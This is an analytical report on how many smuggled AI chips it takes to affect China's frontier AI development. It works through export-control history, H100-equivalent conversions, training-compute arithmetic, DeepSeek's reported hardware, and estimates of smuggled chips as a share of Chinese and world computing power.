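# How many smuggled AI chips it takes to affect a country's frontier AI development

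## The question, the export controls and the units

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models in data centres. Most of the chips discussed here come from the American company Nvidia, which released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, and the H200 and B200 in 2024. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export of such chips to China to slow Chinese work on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anywhere. Smugglers still bring some of the restricted chips into China, and each one slightly reduces the controls' effect.

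There are two ways to ask how much chip smuggling is enough to matter. The threshold question is how many chips would have to be smuggled each year before export controls stopped slowing the country down. The delay question is how much slower the country would go if enforcement cut the flow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raised the threshold question in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), asking how many smuggled chips are too many. The delay question is more useful for deciding what to spend on enforcement, because enforcement usually shrinks a flow without ending it.

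Smuggled chips help a country's AI development by reducing the chip shortage that hinders it. Suppose the country's laboratories would buy a million chips this year in an open market, but can get only 400,000 from home production and licensed imports and another 200,000 from smugglers. They are still 400,000 chips short, and smuggling would have to reach 600,000 chips to close the gap. If the US government licensed a further 300,000, that threshold would fall to 300,000 even if the amount of smuggling stayed the same. A threshold therefore applies only to a given year and a given lawful supply.

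Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smuggled chips may resell at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price or more. Even if a country filled its whole gap with smuggled chips, the controls would still cost it money that could have bought more chips.

### The controls since 2022

Nearly all the evidence concerns China, although American rules also keep these chips from Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that handles export licences, issued the first controls on advanced AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. According to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a chip fell under the rule if it passed both a limit on processing power, set at about the level of the A100, and a limit of 600 gigabytes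 per second on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second limit was included because large training runs spread their work over thousands of chips. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, the rule rested on the assumption that performance equals the quality of the chips times their quantity. Nvidia responded by lawfully selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links.

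BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and Epoch AI dates the end of A800 and H800 sales to that month. Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market, the much less powerful H20, and began shipping it in February 2024. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well. According to Epoch AI, China had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

After that the policy loosened. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then began to restrict H20 imports itself. On December 8 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200. On January 13, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists conditions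 on the licences, including that the chips pass through an American testing laboratory and that total shipments to China be capped at half of what American users receive. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

It also did not legalise smuggling H200s. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that shipments of the same chips to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. An H200 brought into China from Southeast Asia without a licence is therefore still contraband, even though the same chip can enter from the United States with a licence.

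### What counts as smuggling

Smuggling means physically moving export-controlled chips into a country in breach of the controls. Grunewald and Aird restrict the word to chips that cross the border into China, including Hong Kong and Macao. They expect most of these chips to travel inside servers rather than bare. In their example, Alibaba would not be smuggling if it filled a data centre in Indonesia with H100s and trained its models there from China, because no chip would enter China. This would have been legal in 2023, when they wrote.

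Remote access means using chips abroad over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud company. Epoch AI also leaves it out of its smuggling estimates, and notes that American rules generally permit it, subject to limits on end use and to sanctions screening. Tang and Tran call it a path of least resistance for firms that cannot import the chips. Smuggling estimates therefore cover only one of several gaps in the controls.

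Chip smuggling breaks American law, but selling controlled chips is not an offence inside China, so traders there can look for customers fairly openly and reporters can try to count the traders. Diversion is the step at which chips leave lawful supply and start towards a forbidden destination. Customs officers may seize a diverted server on the way, or it may end up somewhere else, so the number of diverted chips alleged in an indictment is not a direct count of chips in Chinese data centres.

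### Flow and stock

A flow is the number of chips a country acquires in a year, and a stock is the number it holds on a given date. Writers on smuggling quote both, sometimes within a paragraph of each other, and the two can differ greatly.

Take the imaginary country again, with its 400,000 lawful chips and 200,000 smuggled ones a year, and give it a million chips already installed. Smuggling supplies a third of its yearly flow. If enforcement stopped every smuggled chip on January 1, the country would end the year with 1.4 million chips where it would have had 1.6 million, a loss of one eighth. After three years it would have 2.2 million and not 2.8 million, a loss of about a fifth. The loss creeps up towards a third but takes years to get near it, because nobody takes back the chips that came in before. (The sum ignores wear. Epoch AI puts the likely life of an Nvidia AI chip at three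 to six years.)

Steep growth in the yearly flows has the opposite effect, because recent arrivals then make up most of the stock and cutting them makes a difference sooner. Worldwide, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. A smuggled flow that stays level therefore shrinks by that factor every year as a share of world supply. A threshold set in 2023 as a number of units a year would be much smaller by 2026, relative to what American laboratories install.

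### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips by the unit is misleading because chips differ enormously in speed. The usual remedy is to count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. "8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. With fewer digits, a chip runs faster but makes more rounding errors.

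The computing power of a consignment of 25,000 chips can vary eightfold depending on the model. If the chips are A100s, which Epoch AI rates at a little under a third of an H100, the consignment comes to about 7,900 H100e. If they are H100s it comes to 25,000, and if they are B200s to roughly 63,000. The H20 counts for even less than the A100. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia had produced about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Together they amount to some 218,000 H100e, equivalent to fewer than 90,000 B200s.

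Epoch AI does not state the B200's factor in its list of smuggling cases, but it can be worked out from the totals. One case has 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and a total of 141,000 H100e. If the other half are H100s or the equally fast H200s, they account for 40,000 H100e, which leaves 101,000 for the 40,000 B200s, or about 2.5 each. The same calculation also gives about 2.5 for a second case, with 50,000 chips of which 80% are B200s.

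Erich Grunewald, on the other hand, rates a B300 at 3.8 times an H200. The B300 is the later chip, but at 8 bits it is no faster than the B200, so the upgrade alone does not explain the difference. The explanation seems to be the yardstick. For deciding which chips need a licence, BIS uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format it is using. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 cannot. IFP's speeds, in trillions of operations per second, allow the sum to be done both ways:

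| Chip | 8-bit speed | Relative to H100 | Speed × bits, in the lowest format | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100, H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 (in GB200 systems) | 5,000 | 2.5 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 (in GB300 systems) | 5,000 | 2.5 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 3.8 |

The two methods agree for most chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the product of bits and speed stays the same. The B300 is an exception because its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed. 100,000 smuggled B300s therefore count as either 250,000 or 380,000 H100e, depending on whether anyone can use the 4-bit circuits.

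For training, the lower figure seems better, based on evidence from late 2025. Industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train models, and most models were still being trained in 16-bit formats. That could change, and companies were already starting to use 4-bit numbers to run finished models. The lower figure may also be slightly too high. A B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server is rated about 10% below the same chip in Nvidia's large GB200 racks, which would put the figure nearer 2.3, but this difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in any estimate of smuggling.

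The H100e is also a better measure of capacity for training than for running models for users, where the bottleneck is often how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 looks weak in the table above, yet IFP considers it highly competitive for its price on some of that work. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for running models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6 times.

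### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A simple product links it to chips:

training FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

The rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip, in FLOP per second, for the number format the run uses. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The seconds are the length of the run.

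An H100 is rated at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in an 8-bit format. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, 10,000 H100s would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds). In a 16-bit format, the rated speed and the total are both half as high.

In this formula, halving the number of chips doubles the training time. A laboratory with 5,000 chips can do the same run in 180 days. With 1,000 chips it needs 900 days, if the hardware lasts that long, and by then the frontier will have advanced. CNAS likewise says that training a frontier model on fewer or older chips is possible in theory, but slower and more expensive. The formula sets no minimum number of chips for a training run, so any threshold needs a stated test, such as finishing a run of a given size within a set number of months.

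Analysts also run the formula in reverse to estimate chips from models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, divides a year's training work by the available chip-hours to estimate a dedicated training cluster of about 128,000 H100e. It then goes from a minimum national stock of 558,000 H100e to 2.8 million by assuming 20% utilisation of the whole fleet, to allow for chips that are in reserve, in transit or idle between runs. This differs from the utilisation in the formula, which describes how hard the chips work during a run.

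### Three views of what to count

Analysts mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which chips to count. One view is that supplying a single laboratory is enough to affect frontier development, so the relevant flow is whatever sustains one frontier developer. Grunewald and Aird set this, "somewhat arbitrarily", at more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations. Another view is that national totals matter most, because many laboratories, their experiments and their users draw on the same supply. IFP therefore compares all the computing power in China with all of it in the United States. A third view is that chip counts matter little because China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that it does, but ChinaTalk disputes this in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

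## The view that supplying one laboratory is enough

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published the first threshold for smuggled AI chips: more than 25,000 a year. They chose it as the scale at which smuggling would "partly void" the export controls. The A100 and the H100 both qualified at the time. Partly voiding the controls is a lower bar than filling the whole shortage, which is the bar in the threshold question.

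They took the number from the reported size of one cluster. They cite an estimate by Patel and Wong that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Other laboratories were building on a similar scale. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, and Meta had started one of 16,000 A100s in 2022. The figure is a rough measure of computing power, because an A100 counts the same as a far faster H100.

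When Grunewald and Aird wrote, Chinese companies had little need for smuggled chips. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had recently ordered about 500,000 A800s, which were legal to export, for delivery in 2023 and 2024. The order may have been as small as 200,000 chips if they spent part of the money on H800s. Smuggling in 25,000 A100s would have added about 5% to the larger figure. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) cites reporting that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because they were nearly as good as the A100 and H100. Industry sources told CSIS that large operations to smuggle H100s were running by early 2024, a few months after the ban on the A800 and H800.

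### Would 25,000 chips a year last five years?

Grunewald and Aird also claimed that 25,000 state-of-the-art chips a year should sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about five years, until roughly 2028. The strength of this claim depends largely on what "sustain" means.

Suppose "enough" means keeping up with the largest American clusters, and the laboratory keeps getting 25,000 chips a year. Each year it gets the best Nvidia chip available: H100s in 2023 and 2024, B200s in 2025 and B300s in 2026. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 16-bit speeds that make a B200 worth about 2.3 H100s and a B300 about 2.5. The laboratory would then hold the equivalent of 50,000 H100s at the end of 2024, about 107,000 a year later and about 170,000 at the end of 2026. But by March 2025 the American company xAI had 200,000 H100s in a single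 cluster in Memphis, according to CSIS. The Chinese laboratory would have had a quarter as much after two years of smuggling, and after four years it would still have less than xAI had in early 2025.

If "sustain" only means that the laboratory can keep training and releasing good models, the claim is much more plausible. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, says it trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s.

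Grunewald and Aird recognized that chip needs would grow. They answer in a footnote that smuggling would grow too, especially as the world made more chips. The threshold then becomes closer to a fixed share of world production than a fixed 25,000 chips a year. They equate 200,000 smuggled chips with about 4% of the controlled chips they expected manufacturers to produce in 2025, so 25,000 would be about 0.5%.

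To keep pace with world sales, the computing power of the smuggled flow would have to grow about 2.5 times a year. Nvidia's best chip became eight times faster at 16 bits between the A100 in 2020 and the B300 in 2025, or about 1.5 times a year, and a smuggler who always gets the newest chip benefits from that without moving any more boxes. The rest has to come from extra units, which would have to increase by about 1.65 times a year. Starting from 25,000 in 2023, that means some 68,000 chips in 2025, 112,000 in 2026 and 185,000 in 2027. (The sales trend only covers the period since 2024, so the first step is a guess.)

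Smuggling may not grow at this rate on its own. Higher production makes more chips available for diversion and any one order less conspicuous, but a bigger flow of smuggled chips also attracts attention. Grunewald and Aird thought there was perhaps a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the flow passing 25,000. They put the chance that the flow would pass that level in 2025 at about 20%, even if Chinese actors aimed for large quantities and the United States took no new countermeasures.

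### Concentration instead of national totals

A later version of the argument still concerns a single laboratory but doesn't assume a fixed annual flow of chips. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas asks whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one of its laboratories to match American ones. He compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a state doesn't need as many warheads as its rival. He expected the United States to have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. (He also gives 4.8 million for China, but the parts of his estimate add up to 4.6 million.) A cluster of 100,000 chips would use only about 2% of China's total.

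The number of chips needed to train a frontier model keeps rising. CSIS gives figures of about 25,000 for GPT-4 and about 100,000 for xAI's Memphis cluster, then the largest. It expects clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 next, possibly reaching a million, and says that training one frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030. CSIS thinks China can match the earlier sizes by combining smuggled chips, cut-down Nvidia chips and Huawei's own, but that this combination will fall short once the minimum is in the millions. If that is right, smuggling could for a few years decide whether China can train frontier models, but after that it would not be enough.

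The 2% figure understates how hard it would be to concentrate enough computing power in one laboratory, because CSIS counts all chips equally, regardless of performance. About 1.9 million of its 4.6 million chips are H20s and a planned successor, the B20. At 0.15 H100e each, a laboratory would need about 670,000 H20s to match 100,000 H100s. Another 1.9 million are Huawei Ascend chips projected for 2024 and 2025, but Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910s of both types in 2025. If they are right, the total is much smaller than 4.6 million.

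CSIS leaves smuggled chips out of its total because they are too hard to count, but it thinks China could fill a 100,000-chip cluster even without them. A smuggled consignment of H100s or B200s can still matter more than its share of the national count suggests, because those chips are far more useful for such a cluster than H20s.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (October 2024), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached a similar view in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. They found that AI chips in China were mostly scattered, and that the largest known clusters there were a third the size of the largest American ones. They put the American clusters at about 100,000 chips, which implies about 33,000 for the Chinese ones. They thought a concerted effort could produce clusters larger than any in the United States in less than a year.

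In 2022 the Chinese state began the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is supposed to share computing power across the country much as a grid shares electricity. CSIS gives the network's 2025 target as 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), with 60% of that in national hubs. CSIS rates an H100 at 4 petaflops, or 0.004 exaflops, so the target equals 75,000 H100s. At the roughly 2 petaflops used for the H100 elsewhere in this field, it equals 150,000. Either way, the target amounts to about one large American cluster of 2024 or early 2025, spread over many sites. CSIS suspects that Beijing may have chosen a modest target to avoid alarming Washington.

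Spreading a training run over distant sites is hard because the chips constantly exchange results. CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already train some models this way, but says the approach would require breakthroughs in methods that let sites work without waiting for each other.

### How smuggled chips reach a buyer

How hard it is for a laboratory to get 25,000 smuggled chips depends partly on the size of the typical deal. Grunewald and Aird compared two ways the trade might work in 2025. Their central estimate was 1,500 chips a year if many shell companies placed small orders, and 14,000 if a few front companies bought in bulk. The ranges are very wide (10 to 190,000 for small orders, 900 to 210,000 for bulk), but in the central case only bulk buying gets near 25,000. Grunewald and Aird also thought smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a buyer got per dollar by about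 20% with small orders and 3% with bulk ones, assuming that the smugglers took no profit.

Later reporting describes chips being smuggled in batches of a few thousand. In mid-2024 The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks. According to CSIS, each network gave evidence of having completed more than $100 million in Chinese transactions. At the H100's original retail price of $44,000, which Blablová and Rahman give, $100 million buys about 2,300 chips, and fewer at smugglers' prices. The Cipher Brief describes a Texas case in which a businessman and his company pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million in H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the same $44,000 price, that is about 3,600 chips. A laboratory would need all the chips from about seven operations of that size to collect 25,000.

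Epoch AI's list also includes a few very large cases, including the two mentioned earlier, of 80,000 and 50,000 chips. If all the chips in either case reached one laboratory, it would have about two or three times the threshold of 25,000. However, a single smuggling operation can have many customers.

### What DeepSeek has

There is more evidence about DeepSeek's hardware than about any other laboratory's, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used large computers for trading before it turned to general AI. By mid-2022, before the export controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Only four other companies in China had as many, all of them large technology firms.

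In early 2025 SemiAnalysis claimed, citing anonymous industry sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation (the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20) besides the A100s. Here is its breakdown, as CSIS reports it, converted to H100e:

| Chip | Claimed number | H100e | Lawfully on sale in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | about 3,200 | Until October 2022 |
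| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, when SemiAnalysis wrote |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |

The total is about 28,000 H100e, close to one year of the Grunewald and Aird flow if that flow consists of H100s. Only the H100s could not have entered China lawfully. They make up a sixth of the chips but more than a third of the computing power.

DeepSeek's paper on V3 mentions only H800s. CSIS thinks the company did train V3 on them, because many of its techniques make sense only as ways to work around slow links between chips. But CSIS adds that DeepSeek could still have had H100s, and that a company with illegally exported chips would have a reason to keep quiet about them. Some Chinese news reports say DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on H100s.

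DeepSeek could not serve everyone who wanted to use its models after R1 made it famous in January 2025. The service suffered outages, and the company stopped accepting new users for a while. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing power is far more likely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the bans on advanced chips were. A flow of smuggled chips large enough to train one laboratory's models may therefore be too small for the laboratory to offer them widely.

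### The Blackwell allegations

In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to six people with knowledge of the matter, data centres in countries that could lawfully buy the chips received them first, and the smugglers then took the servers apart and brought the parts into China.

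Gizmodo's *Nvidia reports of an elaborate Chinese GPU smuggling operation are far fetched* quotes Nvidia's reply that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of such "phantom data centers". This denial covers only that method, so it could be true even if DeepSeek had obtained Blackwells in some other way.

A senior Trump administration official went further in February 2026, saying DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells that were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to a Telegraph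 India article under the same headline.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips, but it seems to have missed some. DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the finished models. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported traces of Blackwell chips in those weights and in the weights of four other models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

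Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes these numbers but doesn't completely erase them. Unemployment Labs generated starting values for many combinations of hardware and settings, then looked for matches in the published weights. This method can distinguish the B200 and B300, which have 148 cores, from the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which have 152.

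The best match for each of the six models reached between 49 and 1,385 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. With about 6 trillion combinations to try, Unemployment Labs expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

Unemployment Labs says the weights cannot show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. A Chinese laboratory can rent Blackwells abroad and leave the same traces in the weights. Strictly speaking, the match identifies only the chip that generated the starting values, though it would be odd to set up a model on one kind of chip and then train it on another.

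Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each final training run used, from the size of the model, the amount of training data and an assumed run of around two or three months:

| Model | Matching chips | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
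| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers are not confident in these counts. Still, the figures for DeepSeek roughly agree with the "several thousand" in The Information's report. If all five runs had taken place at the same time on separate chips, they would have used 6,600 to 9,250 H100e by the best estimates, and at most about 23,000. The counts leave out experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve users, so the companies' holdings must be larger.

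The chip types fit smuggling better for V4-Flash than for V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The operation in The Information's report relied on eight-chip servers, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. V4-Flash matches the chips that go into such servers. V4-Pro and Kimi K3 match chips that Nvidia puts in much larger racks, which should be harder to take apart and carry across a border. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot rented at least some of their Blackwells abroad. American officials have nonetheless accused Moonshot, too, of using banned Nvidia chips. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, cited intelligence sources for the claim.

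### Making a cluster out of smuggled chips

A laboratory that buys from several smugglers is likely to end up with several kinds of chip, whose computing power doesn't simply add up. In an ordinary training run, all the chips work on one step and then wait for the slowest to finish before starting the next. If a laboratory divides each step equally among 10,000 H100s and 10,000 A100s, the H100s finish early and sit idle, so the cluster performs like 20,000 A100s, or about 6,300 H100e. This is less than the 10,000 H100e it would have using the H100s alone.

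Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but using them for something else is simpler. Blablová and Rahman say many Chinese teams run finished models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. ByteDance and Tencent have described such plans. A laboratory with a few thousand smuggled H100s can likewise use all of them for training and serve its users with H20s.

The chips also need fast connections. Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes a second for each H100, while the common PCIe 4.0 standard moves 64. A complete eight-chip server comes with the fast links inside it, but a laboratory that gets smuggled servers must still build the network that joins thousands of them. DeepSeek's success with the H800 suggests that good engineers can work with somewhat slower links.

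Electricity doesn't seem to be an obstacle in China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, or perhaps 140 with the rest of the servers and cooling. Patel and colleagues say Chinese aluminium mills have many substations of several gigawatts each, and that developers could turn these sites into data centres in less than six months. CSIS adds that a smelter's normal power use could hide a large cluster, and that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late.

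Less is known about repairs. The owner of a smuggled server is unlikely to get warranty repairs from Nvidia, so the laboratory needs its own technicians and spare parts. The Decoder reports that eight-chip servers are easier to maintain and transport, which may be one reason smugglers prefer them. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia is developing a way to track the location of Blackwell and later chips, which could make smuggled ones much harder to operate if customers adopt it widely.

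### Rivalry between Chinese companies

The biggest obstacle to concentrating chips in one laboratory may be that Chinese AI companies compete for them. Blablová and Rahman describe an industry split among dozens of developers, a situation that Chinese state media call the "Hundred Model War". They give this as one reason Huawei's output is probably not enough to create a leading model, though the total looks large on paper. The Blackwell traces show a similar spread. Four companies had access to Blackwell chips, while the newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the older Hopper generation.

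The national flow of smuggled chips has to equal the number one laboratory needs divided by that laboratory's share of the flow. If a laboratory needs 25,000 chips, the national threshold is 25,000 if it gets the whole flow and 100,000 if it gets a quarter. The largest Blackwell run from each of the four companies gives a very rough idea of a realistic share. Moonshot's is the biggest, at a little over a third of the four runs' total, which would put the national threshold at about 67,000 chips a year. Some or all of those Blackwells may be rented, so Moonshot's share of smuggled chips could be quite different.

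Beijing could order companies to hand over their chips or lend them to a chosen laboratory, and CSIS expects some centralisation of this kind. A company that wants many identical chips in one place can also use data centres outside China, which is easier than buying from smugglers. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells, equivalent to about 90,000 H100e, are going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. That is more computing power than the best estimates for all five Blackwell training runs combined.

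## The view that national totals decide

A final training run uses only a small part of a country's computing power. By the best estimates, the five Blackwell runs in the last section used fewer than 10,000 H100e in total, while Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million at the end of 2025. The other chips are used for experiments, users' requests, rival laboratories' work or tasks unrelated to frontier AI, such as selecting advertisements.

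Some analysts count national totals because frontier development depends on much of the computing done outside large training runs. A laboratory tests ideas in many small runs before it commits to a large one, and it needs chips to serve the users whose payments fund the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts the chips that leading developers use for research and inference (running finished models) as well as for training.

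Laboratories also share chips by renting them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, so one laboratory can use the same chips this year that a competitor uses the next. CNAS wrote in 2023 that to keep pace with the United States, China needs enough chips for several laboratories. It still wanted enforcement to hold smuggling well below the needs of a single laboratory, ideally to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

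National totals can mislead because they include many chips that do no frontier work. Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to recommend content and advertisements. Epoch AI's Josh You makes the same point about the world as a whole in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A total shows how much computing power a country could put into frontier AI, which may be far more than it actually does.

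### Smuggled chips as a share of China's supply

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) compared the chips smuggled into China in 2024 with all the AI chips China acquired that year. The rest were H20s, which Nvidia could still legally sell there, and Huawei's Ascend chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, extrapolated from press reports, was about 140,000 smuggled chips. Those chips would account for 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the inference capacity (range 1% to 30%).

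The medians differ because of the H20. Grunewald and Fist assume that an H100 runs at 40% of its rated speed in training but only 12% in inference, where memory is the bottleneck. For the H20, a slower chip that is less limited by memory, they assume 60% in training and 80% in inference. Multiplying these percentages by the chips' 8-bit speeds gives 178 trillion useful operations per second for an H20 in training, compared with 792 trillion for an H100. In inference, both chips perform about 237 trillion. One H20 is therefore equivalent to less than a quarter of an H100 for training, but to one H100 for inference.

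A short calculation roughly reproduces both medians. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate for 2024 to 103,000 H100e. If that was 10% of the new training capacity, the total was 1.03 million. Grunewald and Fist count a million H20s, worth 224,000 H100s for training, which leaves about 700,000 for Huawei. They give Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, the same utilisation as the H100, so its relative value stays the same for inference. In numbers of H100s that could do the same work:

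| Chips acquired in 2024 | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| H20 | 224,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Huawei (the remainder) | 703,000 | 703,000 |
| Total | 1,030,000 | 1,806,000 |
| Smuggled share | 10% | 5.7% |

The result depends heavily on Huawei's contribution, which is also the most uncertain part of the total. Grunewald and Fist include 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs that Huawei could assemble from parts made in Taiwan, whether or not it had finished them by the end of the year. If only half of Huawei's contribution was in use, the smuggled share of training capacity rises to 15%. If Chinese laboratories did no training on Huawei chips, it rises to 31%. That last case is extreme, but of 22 notable models with known hardware that developers in China had built on their own by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training. The Economist's *How China is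 still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* attributes a higher range to Grunewald, from a tenth to a half of China's training capacity.

Grunewald and Fist conclude that smuggling "significantly undermines" American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI, but that the controls "still significantly constrain Chinese companies".

They also expected smuggled chips to become a larger part of China's supply in 2025, because the United States restricted the H20 that April and was investigating the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's parts. Epoch AI's later estimate fits this. It puts all the chips smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, or roughly a third of the computing power in China. (This is a share of the stock, counted by rated speed, so the rise from 10% is not a like-for-like comparison.)

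ChinaTalk gets a smaller share by using a broader total. Its total of 2.8 million H100e includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. According to Epoch AI, ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled, or 16% of that total.

### Smuggled chips as a share of the world's

Smuggling looks much less important when China is compared with the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google owned about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

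The 5% covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought lawfully. It excludes smuggled chips, and it also excludes chips rented abroad because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* counts each chip under its owner, not its user. Chinese laboratories therefore have access to more than 5%.

Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap significantly. By its figures, China's 5% share is about 1.1 million H100e and the five American companies have about 14 million, so closing the gap would take about 13 million H100e, or more than 5 million B200s. Catching up with Google alone would take about 1.6 million B200s. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e is about what xAI alone had at the time.

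Smuggled chips can be a large share of a country's computing power but a small share of the world's. Suppose the world has 1,000 chips, of which a rival owns 700, and a country has 60 lawful chips and 30 smuggled ones. The smuggled chips are a third of the country's total but only 3% of the world's. Losing them would cut the country's computing power by a third, which its engineers would notice, but even with them it has only about an eighth as much as its rival.

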